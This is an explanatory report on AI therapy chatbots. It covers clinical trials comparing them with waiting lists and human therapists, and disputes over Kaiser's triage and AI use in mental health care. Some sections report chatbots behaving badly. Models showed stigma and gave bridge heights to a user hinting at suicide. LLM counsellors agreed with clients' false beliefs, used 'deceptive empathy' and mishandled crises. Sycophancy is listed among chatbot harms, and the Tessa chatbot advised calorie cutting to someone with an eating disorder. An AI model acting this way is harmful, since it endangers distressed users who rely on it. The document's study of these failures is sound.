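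Depressed people who used Therabot for four weeks lowered their scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for those on a waiting list. Four weeks later, the total drops were 7.9 and 4.2 points. The researchers estimated the difference between the groups at more than 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. But by the end, the waiting-list group had improved more than half as much as the Therabot group.

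Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as clients in other studies rate theirs with human therapists. Nobody in this trial had a human therapist, so it did not compare the two directly. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the team, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that "there is no replacement for in-person care," but added that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

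### Two AI therapists for social anxiety

Swedish researchers got a less clear result. In *Anna vs. Judith* (2026), Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues assigned 102 adults with social anxiety to an AI assistant that offered CBT, one that offered psychodynamic therapy, or a waiting list. The 11 patients whose interviews appear earlier took part in this trial. Both assistants ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, and a second AI agent checked each reply against treatment guidelines. Patients could send up to 75 messages a day for four weeks.

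On a 68-point scale of social anxiety, scores fell by 9.6 points with the psychodynamic assistant, 8.8 with the CBT assistant and 6.6 on the waiting list. Neither assistant did significantly better than waiting. A month later, only the psychodynamic group was significantly better off than the waiting list.

At the follow-up, the psychodynamic assistant's patients scored 7.9 points below the waiting list, and the CBT assistant's patients scored 6.2 points below it. This doesn't show that the psychodynamic assistant worked better, because its patients had started 2.3 points below the waiting list, while the CBT group had started level with it. Subtracting the starting differences leaves an advantage over the waiting list of about 5.6 points for the psychodynamic assistant and 6.2 for the CBT assistant.

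Both assistants may therefore have helped a little by then. The evidence is weak because 14 of the 34 psychodynamic patients and 11 of the 34 CBT patients did not complete the follow-up questionnaire, compared with three people on the waiting list. If the missing patients were the ones who had not improved, the remaining scores make the assistants look more effective than they were.

### Why a waiting list is a low bar

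Another Swedish trial shows that beating a waiting list proves little. For *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026), Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring gave 220 adults the same nine-week online CBT programme and kept another 43 on a waiting list. In the programme, 88 people received weekly written feedback from human therapists, 88 received feedback drafted by AI, and 44 received none. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.1 for most of the trial, wrote the drafts. A licensed psychologist reviewed each draft before the patient saw it and made no changes.

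All groups started at around 40 points on the same 68-point scale. The table gives the average scores of those who answered the final questionnaire.

| Group | Social anxiety after nine weeks |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | 40.0 |
| Programme without feedback | 24.4 |
| Programme with human feedback | 24.2 |
| Programme with AI feedback | 28.2 |

Every version of the programme easily beat the waiting list, including the one in which nobody wrote to the patients. After statistical adjustment, the treated groups combined ended up 13.6 points better off than the waiting list. A chatbot six points worse than a therapist who achieved that result would still beat the waiting list by 7.6 points, and its makers could truthfully advertise a substantial effect.

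A waiting list may also make a treatment look better than it is. Some people who know that help is coming in two months will put off looking for it elsewhere.

### What it takes to show that AI is no worse

To show that AI can match a therapist, researchers need a non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance how much worse the AI may be and still count as good enough, then compare it with human treatment and check whether the results rule out a bigger shortfall. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

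In the feedback trial, the researchers set the limit at 3.3 points, or 0.30 standard deviations. In their main analysis, which included the weekly scores of people who later dropped out, patients with AI feedback did 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 3.6 points in the AI's favour to 5.9 points in the therapists' favour. Because 5.9 points is over the limit, the trial did not show that AI feedback was good enough, and because the interval includes zero, it did not show that AI feedback was worse.

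The trial was simply too small. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.30² ≈ 175

The 0.30 is the limit, in standard deviations, on how far the AI can fall short of the therapists. The 1.96 sets a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing an AI that falls short by exactly that limit, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of passing an AI that equals the therapists. The trial had final scores from only 48 people in each group. Weekly questionnaires make up for some of the shortfall, but the researchers stopped recruiting at 263 people instead of the 480 they had planned.

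A trial comparing AI with human treatment has to be large enough, and the human treatment has to work. Otherwise, the AI might only be no worse than a treatment that doesn't work. In the feedback trial, patients who received feedback did not do detectably better than those who worked through the programme alone. Feedback may still have helped, because earlier research suggests that human support adds a little to online therapy, and only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire. But a larger trial could find AI feedback as good as human feedback simply because neither adds much.

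Researchers have sometimes used the term "noninferior" loosely. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a four-week trial in which Woebot, an older chatbot with scripted content, was "noninferior" to a clinician-led CBT group, but the trial reported no significance test.

### A chatbot against a group of twenty

The largest comparison with human therapy so far appears to favour AI. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 977 distressed Israeli university students to the chatbot Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The therapy groups of about 20 met for 90 minutes a week with a licensed clinical psychologist. Kai worked through WhatsApp or iMessage and combined CBT, mindfulness and other methods. Clinicians reviewed conversations that Kai's software flagged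 as dangerous.

| Average anxiety score (0 to 21) | Before | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 |

On anxiety, Kai outperformed group therapy by about two points. But anxiety rose as much among students in group therapy as among those on the waiting list, so Kai was compared with a treatment that had no measurable effect. The trial took place in Israel in 2025, and the war that year may have raised everyone's anxiety. Group therapy did help with depression, and Kai's lead there was only 0.65 points, which did not meet the researchers' own standard for significance.

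Students also got far less individual attention in the groups than with Kai. If the members of a group shared the time equally, each would have about four and a half minutes a week to speak, while the average Kai user spent 82 minutes a week on the chatbot and could use it at any hour. The trial is therefore good evidence that some distressed students do better with a chatbot than in a large therapy group. It does not compare Kai with one-on-one therapy, which is what most therapists have in mind when they call themselves irreplaceable.

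Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. A second paper by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, reports nearly identical results for 995 students. It seems to describe the same trial, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the researchers' view that Kai is "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

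Reviews that pool many trials do not yet settle much about whether AI therapy works. *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms* covers 16 trials with 2,875 participants, but only one trial used generative AI, so the review mostly covers older software. According to Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, a more recent review of generative AI found a modest reduction in depressive symptoms, in trials too weak to show whether the technology caused it.

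### When experts mark the session

Finding out whether clients recover takes months, so some researchers have experts score the therapist's work instead. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, had 227 people talk to a licensed CBT therapist, to a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 or Claude, or to the same model with added software for clinical reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts on a standard scale of CBT skill without knowing which therapist or model had conducted each session. Models with the added software scored higher than the human therapists, including on empathy. Participants rated these models and the therapists about equally.

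The software belongs to Limbic, the British company that ran the study. Only six therapists delivered the human sessions, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), and each participant had a single session by text. Most therapists work by talking, so a typed session tests them in an unfamiliar medium. Limbic also reports a 52% recovery rate among the heaviest users of its clinical software, compared with 33% among those who used it less. These users were not part of the randomised comparison, and people who are getting better may keep using an app for longer.

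Other studies disagree about where AI is strong. In *Mind Companion* (2026), experts read short extracts from therapy and compared the therapist's reply with one by GPT-5.2. They rated overall quality at an average of 5.30 for GPT-5.2 and 3.52 for the therapist. They also judged 90% of the AI's replies to be consistent with acceptance and commitment therapy, the method the system was built to deliver, compared with 38% of the therapist's. That measure would unfairly lower the score of a therapist who was using a different method. By contrast, *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which AI's suggestions sometimes approached human quality but lacked the depth of an experienced clinician's.

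PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports a third pattern, in which the chatbot conveyed empathy and validated feelings better than human practitioners but had trouble identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting the treatment to him. The German therapists in Wagner and Schwind's survey expected almost the reverse, rating empathic support as AI's greatest weakness. They could still object that the chatbot conveyed empathy without feeling any, but they can no longer assume that clients will notice the difference in what it writes.

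### Replies without a name

*When ELIZA Meets Therapists* (Hatch et al., 2025) tested whether people can tell ChatGPT's replies from those of therapists. In the
 study, 830 participants read replies to short descriptions of couples in therapy. Thirteen therapists wrote some of the replies, and ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, wrote the rest. Participants did little better than guessing at telling them apart, and generally rated ChatGPT's replies higher on qualities such as empathy and cultural competence. ChatGPT's replies tended to be longer, which may partly explain their higher ratings.

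Hlynsson and colleagues summarise several blind tests in which both clinicians and laypeople were close to chance at telling whether a reply came from a human or an AI, and sometimes preferred the AI's. However, raters in such tests judge replies to somebody else's problem. They have not disclosed anything personal and do not have to return for another session.

People judge a reply partly by who they think wrote it. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine experiments in which more than 6,000 people received AI-written replies under different labels. People found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written it. In *Revealing the Source* (2024), Jain, Pareek and Carlbring found that ratings of human replies rose once people were told who had written them, while ratings of AI replies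 hardly changed.

These results support the argument that clients value a therapist's effort, but a person can like a reply less and still benefit from it just as much. The Swedish feedback trial tested this. Half of the patients in the feedback groups were told the truth about who was writing to them, and the other half were deceived, with their prior consent to being misled about parts of the treatment. Before treatment, 74% of applicants had rated the programme as more credible with a human giving the feedback. Yet what patients were told had no detectable effect on their symptoms or alliance ratings.

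Expectations can matter in social anxiety, even though this finding might seem to refute the idea that clients need to believe in a human. The researchers cite an experiment in which patients who took a real antidepressant but were told it was a placebo with side effects responded less than a third as often as patients who knew what they were taking.

But the patients in the feedback trial did not fully believe what they were told about who had written to them. At the end, they rated the writer from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those told that it was a human gave an average of 46.5, slightly towards AI, and the others gave 26.5. The trial therefore compared patients who suspected AI with patients who suspected it more strongly, and neither group resembles a client who has seen her therapist in person for a year.

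The recruitment advertisements also mentioned AI, which would have put off people who wanted nothing to do with it. Afterwards, the researchers offered to reveal who had really written each patient's feedback, and only about 20% of patients wanted to know. Most people may not care much who writes them one message a week about homework.

### What an alliance score measures

Patients in the *Anna vs. Judith* trial rated their alliance with the AI assistants every week on a scale from 0 to 30, and the averages rose from about 22 in the first week to about 25 in the fourth. Users of earlier, simpler chatbots also gave high scores. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (2021), Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, who all worked at Woebot, reported high scores for the company's chatbot. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational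 Agent (Wysa)* (2022), Beatty, Malik and colleagues found that users rated their bond with the app at 3.98 out of 5 within five days of installing it.

An alliance questionnaire records one person's impression. In the widely used Working Alliance Inventory, clients rate statements about whether they agree with the therapist on goals and whether they believe the therapist likes and appreciates them. Agreement on goals means much the same with a chatbot as with a person. But a client who says her therapist likes her could be right or wrong, and the therapist can fill in her own version of the questionnaire. If a chatbot has no feelings, a user who says it likes him is either mistaken or means something looser, such as that it is pleasant to talk to. *From Alliance to Nexus* (Brünahl, 2026) questions whether "alliance" is the right word for such a relationship.

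High scores therefore mean that users feel understood and think the work is heading in the right direction. The scores don't measure whether the relationship is mutual, which therapists say it cannot be with a machine. They also exclude people who disliked the chatbot and stopped using it before answering the questionnaire.

Even so, a one-sided bond might help. In the feedback trial, patients with a stronger alliance had somewhat milder symptoms a few weeks later, after allowing for how ill they already were. The link was small. One extra point on the 30-point alliance scale was associated with a score about 0.11 points lower on the 68-point anxiety scale. The analysis combined patients who received human feedback with those who received AI feedback, and according to the paper the result would not survive correction for the number of tests run, so it gives little support to either therapists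 or chatbot companies.

In the Kai trial, lonely students wrote about twice as many words a week to Kai as other students (2,490 compared with 1,217), and their anxiety fell further. Anxiety also fell further among students who fear abandonment or avoid closeness. Therapists say a human relationship matters most for these people. But the trial measured symptoms, not whether the students had become better at trusting other people. A student who fears rejection could become calmer by talking to an AI that will never reject her, but be no more ready to make a friend.

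### Stigma, bridges and other failures

A chatbot can help users on average and still have a few dangerous conversations. In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers*, Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) looked for such conversations by testing GPT-4o, several versions of Meta's Llama, and commercial therapy chatbots.

The researchers first gave the models descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with each person. The models showed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than towards people with depression. The researchers then sent messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania and other symptoms. In one, a user says he has just lost his job and asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. Some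 chatbots expressed sympathy and then gave him the height of a bridge. The models responded inappropriately to about a fifth or more of such messages, and human therapists who answered the same messages did clearly better.

Iftikhar and colleagues (2025) worked with seven trained peer counsellors and three licensed psychologists for 18 months on *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. The counsellors held sessions with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama that had instructions to use CBT, and the psychologists reviewed simulated sessions. They identified 15 kinds of ethical violation in five groups:

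- ignoring the client's circumstances and giving generic advice
- collaborating poorly, for example by lecturing the client or agreeing with his false beliefs
- "deceptive empathy", such as saying "I understand" to create a sense of connection
- unfair discrimination
- handling crises badly

If the user knows he is talking to software, it is debatable whether "I understand" is a violation. The failures in a crisis are harder to excuse. But a list of violations does not show how often they occur, or how often human counsellors also lecture their clients.

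Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so their failure rates may not hold for the chatbots of late 2026. The problem may remain, though, since the newer and larger models in Moore's study showed as much stigma as the older ones. GPT-5.2 impressed the experts in *Mind Companion*, but they were judging ordinary therapy extracts, so their ratings are not evidence that the problem is gone. Anyone with access to a current model could repeat Moore's tests in an afternoon, but they would need new messages, because developers may well have trained their models on the question about bridges.

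Nobody knows how common such failures are in everyday use. In August 2026, a team including Alexander Diel, John Torous and Pim Cuijpers published a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that the team listed 22 types of harm but found it unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

Treatment trials are unlikely to answer this question, because they usually exclude the people most at risk. Both Swedish trials excluded anyone with a significant risk of suicide, yet 11 people in the feedback trial reported suicidal thoughts at the end. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* argues that chatbots must either be shown to work for more severe conditions or be offered only for limited purposes, such as managing mild depression. Therapists cannot screen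 clients as strictly as trials do, since a client who comes for help with shyness may turn out to be suicidal in the third session.

### Which objections the experiments reach

Therabot and Kai both did better than a waiting list, Kai with hundreds of students, so the claim that no machine can help a distressed person now looks wrong. The claims that people cannot feel a bond with a machine and that AI's replies sound cold also look doubtful. Therapists who rely on these claims would have a stronger case if they argued that the bond is one-sided, because client questionnaires cannot disprove that.

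The experiments strengthen the objection about responsibility. Staff monitored Therabot, clinicians were on call for Kai, and a psychologist read all the AI feedback in Sweden. Even in *Anna vs. Judith*, where encryption kept the researchers from reading the conversations, patients could flag a reply for a psychologist to review. The good results therefore come from AI backed by professionals, and are weaker evidence about people using ChatGPT alone. However, the psychologist in Sweden never found anything to correct, which a health service might treat as a reason to stop paying for the review.

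None of the trials described here tested therapists' claims about what clients gain from a human relationship. A test would have to assign people with serious relationship problems to a human therapist or an AI for a year or more, then assess their marriages and friendships as well as their symptoms. The longest treatment in these trials lasted 12 weeks. The trials also did not test whether clients could manage after losing access to the chatbot, so they don't address some therapists' worries about dependency.

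The best evidence on boundaries is a complaint from one patient in *Anna vs. Judith*, who found it overwhelming that the app kept responding no matter what and asked for built-in limits on daily and weekly use. The app already had a limit of 75 messages a day, but the patient evidently did not feel limited by it.

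## Jobs and workplace disputes

A chatbot can replace a therapist even if it does worse in trials, as long as whoever pays for the treatment chooses it. People who work in mental health care disagree about whether this is happening. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (April 2026), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in the field. A month earlier, therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health care company, had gone on strike partly because they believed AI was already taking over their work.

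### Four meanings of "replacement"

Wright and the strikers could both be right, because replacing therapists can mean cutting their posts, giving them fewer hours or clients, paying them less, or moving some of their tasks to software or less qualified staff.

| What happens | Records that would show it | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer posts | Number of licensed clinicians in each role before and after the software arrived, including vacancies left open | Budget cuts, outsourcing, fewer patients |
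| Fewer hours or clients | Weekly sessions per therapist, and unfilled appointments in private practices | A weak economy, changes in insurance cover |
| Lower pay | Wages and fees per session, adjusted for inflation | Insurers cutting their rates for other reasons |
| Tasks moved | Who carried out each step of a client's care before and after | Clerks taking over the task without any AI |

A change after a clinic adopts software could have other causes, so a better test would compare clinics that adopted it with similar clinics that did not. Kaiser has mostly offered headcounts, and its therapists have mostly described what they see in their own clinics.

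### Nine triage clinicians, then three

Kaiser both insures and treats people. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) represents about 2,400 of its mental health clinicians in Northern California, and much of their dispute with the company is about triage. According to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), teams of licensed clinicians used to take a brief history from each new patient by phone, ask about self-harm and give a preliminary diagnosis.

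Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland, triaged patients for Kaiser from 2019 until May 2025, when Kaiser moved her to other duties. She told NPR that patients now either speak to an unlicensed operator who reads from a script or complete an online "e-visit". Harimandir Khalsa, a marriage and family therapist, said her triage team in Walnut Creek had shrunk from nine people to three.

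If these accounts are accurate, Kaiser has moved a task from clinicians to clerks and software, and Walnut Creek has lost six triage posts, though the people who held them may not have lost their jobs. Kaiser Permanente (2026) told its staff in March that it had never had a reduction in force among its mental health clinicians in Northern California and had increased the number of licensed clinicians there by 25% in five years. It also enrols more than 400 mental health trainees a year, which suggests that it does not plan to do without therapists.

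Kaiser also told staff that its mental health workforce had doubled in ten years. If both figures count the same kinds of staff, the workforce grew by 60% in the first five years and 25% in the next five (1.6 × 1.25 = 2), so growth has slowed. But the ten-year figure may include staff who are not licensed clinicians. Neither figure shows how many clinicians Kaiser would have hired if it had kept the old triage system.

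Kaiser therapists could keep their jobs but find the work harder. Leemore Federman, a therapist on the union's bargaining team, said in KQED's *Northern California Kaiser therapists hold 1-day strike over AI patient care concerns* (2026) that Kaiser wanted to remove workload limits that give therapists enough time for their existing patients. Kaiser said it needed flexibility to meet record demand. In KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist’s Job?*, reporter April Dembosky said Kaiser hoped AI note-taking would free clinicians to see more patients in a day.

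### A questionnaire with a score

The strikers often called the new triage system AI, but Kaiser has several systems, and most of them are not chatbots.

| System | What it does | Status at Kaiser in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone screening | Operators read scripted questions, and an algorithm helps to gauge the patient's distress | In use |
| E-visit | Scores a patient's multiple-choice answers and recommends a next step | In use |
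| AI scribe | Records a session and drafts the note | Optional for therapists |
| Outside apps | Offer meditation, exercises or short courses, and at least one includes an AI chatbot | Available to members |
| Limbic's AI tools | Would help members to get access to care | Under evaluation in spring, not in use |
| A Kaiser therapy chatbot | Would hold the therapeutic conversation itself | None as of early 2026 |

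The e-visit is for people who think they may have anxiety or depression. It can send them to virtual therapy, a health education class or a self-care app. In its complaint to California's health plan regulator, NUHW (2026) alleged that an algorithm does this "without the oversight of licensed clinicians". Union members infer this partly because recommendations arrive almost as soon as a patient finishes the questionnaire. However, Kaiser said in a 2025 blog post that a health care professional reviews the answers and that patients get a reply within four hours. Both accounts could be true if the software recommends something at once and a professional reviews the answers later, but a patient might already have acted on the recommendation by then.

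Kaiser told CalMatters that the e-visit does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and that patients can phone a person instead. It did not explain what technology the tool runs on. Nothing either side has described requires generative AI. The tool could simply add up a patient's answers, as a clinician would with a paper questionnaire, and send everyone above a certain score to a clinician.

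Unlike a generative chatbot, such a program can't invent advice, but it also can't follow up on an answer that sounds wrong. Marcucci-Morris points out that people with depression often play down their symptoms. If a man ticks "several days" for hopelessness, the program scores that answer as given, whereas a clinician on the phone might notice his flat voice and ask again.

Whether the program counts as AI makes little difference to triage clinicians' jobs. According to NUHW, the union's president, Sophia Mendoza, argues that the e-visit breaks state law however the technology is classified. She made a similar argument about the telephone operators in NUHW's *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators* (2025), objecting that a Kaiser patient with a sore throat gets a nurse while one with severe depression gets a clerk.

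### What therapists allege and what regulators have found

Therapists say the new system misses people in danger. Khalsa told KQED that operators had sent patients who were harming themselves to an outside network when those patients should have spoken to a clinician. Federman described very ill patients who had waited a month. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports that on a typical day up to a third of Khalsa's almost two dozen calls are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in Kaiser's chronic-pain programme, said that patients she refers for intense depression sometimes end up in group classes or never hear back.

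These accounts come from named clinicians in different departments and describe similar failures, so they deserve an investigation. But a clinician who handles complaints mostly meets patients for whom triage went wrong, and the old teams must have missed some cases too. The therapists are also in contract talks, and according to a disclosure in Romeo's article, NUHW helps fund the outlet that first published it. The regulator, the California Department of Managed Health Care, has said only that it is investigating the union's complaint about the e-visit. To find out whether triage has become more dangerous, it could compare how often patients harmed themselves while waiting under each system.

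Kaiser's older failures are better documented. In 2023 it agreed to pay the state a $50 million fine and invest $150 million in mental health care after regulators found serious delays. In a February 2026 settlement with the US Department of Labor, it agreed to pay a $2.8 million penalty and reimburse patients at least $28.3 million. Fines and penalties account for only $52.8 million of these sums, though the union has described them as over $230 million in penalties.

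The federal announcement, which Romeo quotes, accused Kaiser of improperly using people's questionnaire answers to keep them from getting treatment. Kaiser says AI was not involved. The settlement therefore supports the union's complaint about questionnaires more than its fears about AI.

Workers at Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based provider, have complaints more clearly about AI. In late 2024 Rogers announced a partnership with Limbic, the British company whose software outscored human therapists in its own study. Limbic's products for Rogers include an intake chatbot and a voice agent. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist at Rogers, told Romeo that staff had placed a patient at severe risk of suicide in the lowest level of care in her building. She estimated that her group classes, usually of eight or more people, typically include at least one person who should not be there.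 Romeo gives no comparable estimate from before Rogers started using Limbic's products. Rogers replied that only its licensed clinicians decide where patients go. If so, a clinician approved each bad placement, though the software may have contributed by leaving out something the clinician needed to know, such as a history of aggression.

### "Not to replace but to assist"

The union had already won a promise about AI in Southern California, where its therapists went on strike in October 2024 for more than six months. According to NUHW, their 2025 contract says that new technologies, including AI, are intended "not to replace but to assist" therapists. Courthouse News reported that the contract also guarantees full-time therapists five hours a week for work such as answering patients' calls and emails. The four pay rises listed in NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify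 Four-Year Contract* (2025) compound to about 21.5%.

When the northern therapists asked for the same sentence about AI, Kaiser refused. Marcucci-Morris told KQED that managers said they did not intend to replace therapists but would not put this in the contract, because they could not predict the future and needed flexibility. Many companies avoid long-term promises about technology, so Kaiser's refusal alone is weak evidence that it plans to replace them. Therapists have more reason to worry because Kaiser had accepted the sentence in the south shortly before, although it may have done so only to end a long strike.

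The sentence also gives weak protection because it only describes an intention. Kaiser could introduce an AI scribe to assist therapists, then leave vacancies unfilled because each therapist can see more patients. A limit on layoffs would protect jobs more directly. The union says Kaiser wants the power to lay off therapists and send more patients to outside contractors. Kaiser replies that the layoff clause has been in its contracts for decades. Outsourcing therapists' jobs to contractors could happen without any AI.

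On 18 March 2026, the northern therapists went on strike for one day, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported that more than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them. By June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) had offered a joint committee on AI, made up of managers, clinicians and union representatives. The union rejected the offer, and both sides agreed to mediation.

Kaiser based the committee on an agreement with a group of its other unions. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls that agreement "landmark". One of those unions, UNAC/UHCP (2026), has published terms under which the committee will be "a working body" that engages early and makes recommendations on how Kaiser develops and introduces technology. A committee like this could tell therapists about a new triage tool before the tool took over their work. But if the committee can only make recommendations, Kaiser could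 introduce the tool anyway. GovTech reports that Kaiser has also said its proposal would commit it to bargain over changes to work. That goes further than advice but would still not rule out replacing therapists.

Pay was a separate dispute. In *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026), sent to staff just before mediation in August, Kaiser Permanente offered the northern therapists rises of 17.5% over four years, but would not backdate them to September 2025, when the old contract expired. The offer is not evidence that AI has pushed pay down, though the delay in raising pay cost therapists money.

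San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the dispute in July, which Kaiser's executives declined to attend. The supervisors then adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care, according to Gokhale's *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* (2026). They cannot set the terms of Kaiser's contract with its therapists, but the city is a Kaiser customer and could buy coverage elsewhere. The city and other local public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums last year, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* (2026).

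### The helpline that closed

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, had a helpline run by a handful of paid staff and up to 200 volunteers. In March 2023, shortly after the staff voted to form a union, the charity told them it would close the helpline. It planned to offer a chatbot called Tessa to people seeking help. The charity said that more callers were in crisis, which increased its legal risk, and that it did not intend Tessa to replace the helpline. The staff believed the charity was punishing them for forming a union.

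Researchers had built Tessa as a rule-based program about body image. In a trial with 700 women at risk of eating disorders, those who used it became somewhat less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. But in May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted that Tessa had advised her to count calories and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer a day. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline within days. The company that operated Tessa had added generative AI to it, and the charity said it had not known about the change.

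The helpline closed anyway, so callers lost both the people and the program. The paid jobs disappeared even though Tessa could not do them, which is the kind of substitution many therapists fear. However, most of the people answering the helpline were volunteers, and they offered support and referrals rather than therapy. The union vote and the charity's stated concern about legal risk also make it hard to know whether the helpline would have survived without Tessa.

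Tessa's history also shows that a supplier can turn a scripted tool into a generative one with an update. If a workplace contract covers only tools labelled as AI when they are introduced, it could miss the most important change.

### Session records as training material

Some therapists worry that their sessions will be used to build AI that replaces them. Talkspace, an online therapy company, said in 2025 that it was developing a language model for mental health using its anonymised records. Lyra Health, which provides therapy through employers, launched a chatbot for its members the same year. A company with both therapists and a chatbot can offer the chatbot first to people its therapists would have treated.

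Kaiser's therapists told CalMatters that they object to the scribe that records their appointments because the company won't disclose how it uses or shares the data. Marcucci-Morris said she would not want anyone to record her talking about a trauma or a family argument. Clients may hold back if they know that software is recording them. Therapists also fear that Kaiser will make the scribe mandatory. These objections don't show that Kaiser is training a chatbot on the sessions.

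Training AI on session transcripts raises two objections that need different answers. The first concerns the client's privacy, and better anonymisation or the client's informed consent could meet it. The second concerns the therapist's labour. A transcript also contains the therapist's questions and timing, and a client cannot consent on her therapist's behalf to a company using them to build a competitor. The AAMFT's imagined therapist, who has to correct and rate AI summaries without pay, would also be supplying this kind of material. Therapists could ask for payment or for a contract clause that bans training on session data.

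Withholding the data might slow one platform, but it would not stop AI therapy. Therabot's developers trained their model on therapy dialogues written for that purpose, and general-purpose chatbots can already imitate a therapist without a clinic's records.

### How a shortage protects jobs and threatens them

In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for mental health and substance abuse counsellors would grow by 17% between 2024 and 2034, and jobs for psychologists by 6%. Its newer projections reportedly put growth for counsellors at about 18% between 2025 and 2035. It expects total employment to grow by only 3.5% over that decade, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026).

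Such projections rely heavily on past trends and usually assume that technology changes employment gradually, so they would not account for a sudden decision by several large insurers to pay for chatbots. Figures for whole industries are even less informative about therapists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strong growth projected in mental health-related employment* (2024) notes that its industry data include medical secretaries and cleaners, so a clinic that hired ten operators and lost two clinicians would appear to be growing.

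Waiting lists are more immediate evidence of demand. Nearly half of American psychologists had no openings for new patients in September 2025, according to the same survey in which 38% worried about being replaced. Kaiser admitted in its settlement with the state that it had too few mental health providers and that patients had waited too long for individual therapy. A therapist with a waiting list who loses some clients to ChatGPT can replace them within a week.

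But a shortage also gives an insurer a reason to automate. Suppose 1,000 members of a health plan want therapy and its therapists can see 600 of them. The plan buys a chatbot, which takes 300 of the other 400. No therapist loses a client, and the plan can report shorter waits to its regulator. Adding another member to the chatbot costs the plan very little, so it moves 100 of the therapists' clients there as well. The therapists could then see the 100 people who are still waiting, or the plan could leave the next few therapist vacancies open, so that therapists lose posts while those people keep waiting.

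An organisation like Kaiser is more tempted to replace therapy sessions with an app, because it collects premiums in advance and pays for every session out of them. A private practice that charges by the session loses income whenever a client switches to an app, so it has little reason to recommend one.

A shortage also strengthens therapists' bargaining position in a dispute, because an employer cannot easily replace those who leave. By the start of the Southern California strike, one in four of the therapists Kaiser had hired there since January 2021 had left. The company could respond by improving pay and workloads, as the union wants, or by finding ways to need fewer therapists.

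## Ethics codes and laws

Ethics codes and laws apply to many more therapists than a union contract, which covers one employer, and some of the laws also apply to the companies that make chatbots. The main American ethics codes are older than ChatGPT, so therapists have to work out how rules about tape recorders, colleagues and trainees apply to software. Since 2025, several states have passed laws that specifically address AI. In Illinois, a company that offers AI therapy without a licensed professional conducting it can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

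### Old duties and new software

An ethics code binds the members of the association that wrote it. Members of the American Psychological Association agree to follow its code, and the association's ethics committee can open a case against members who break it. Licensing boards can also adopt the code, so a psychologist who never joined the association may still have to follow it. The association's guidelines and advisories are only recommendations.

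The American Psychological Association's current ethics code dates from 2002 and has been amended twice. *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), a draft of the association's next code, has a section on technology. Sixty-six groups commented on the draft, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025). The revision was still under way in August 2026, when the task force planned to discuss the latest draft at the association's convention (American Psychological Association, *Ethics Committee Presents*). The draft is not yet binding, but it shows how the people revising the code think existing duties apply to AI.

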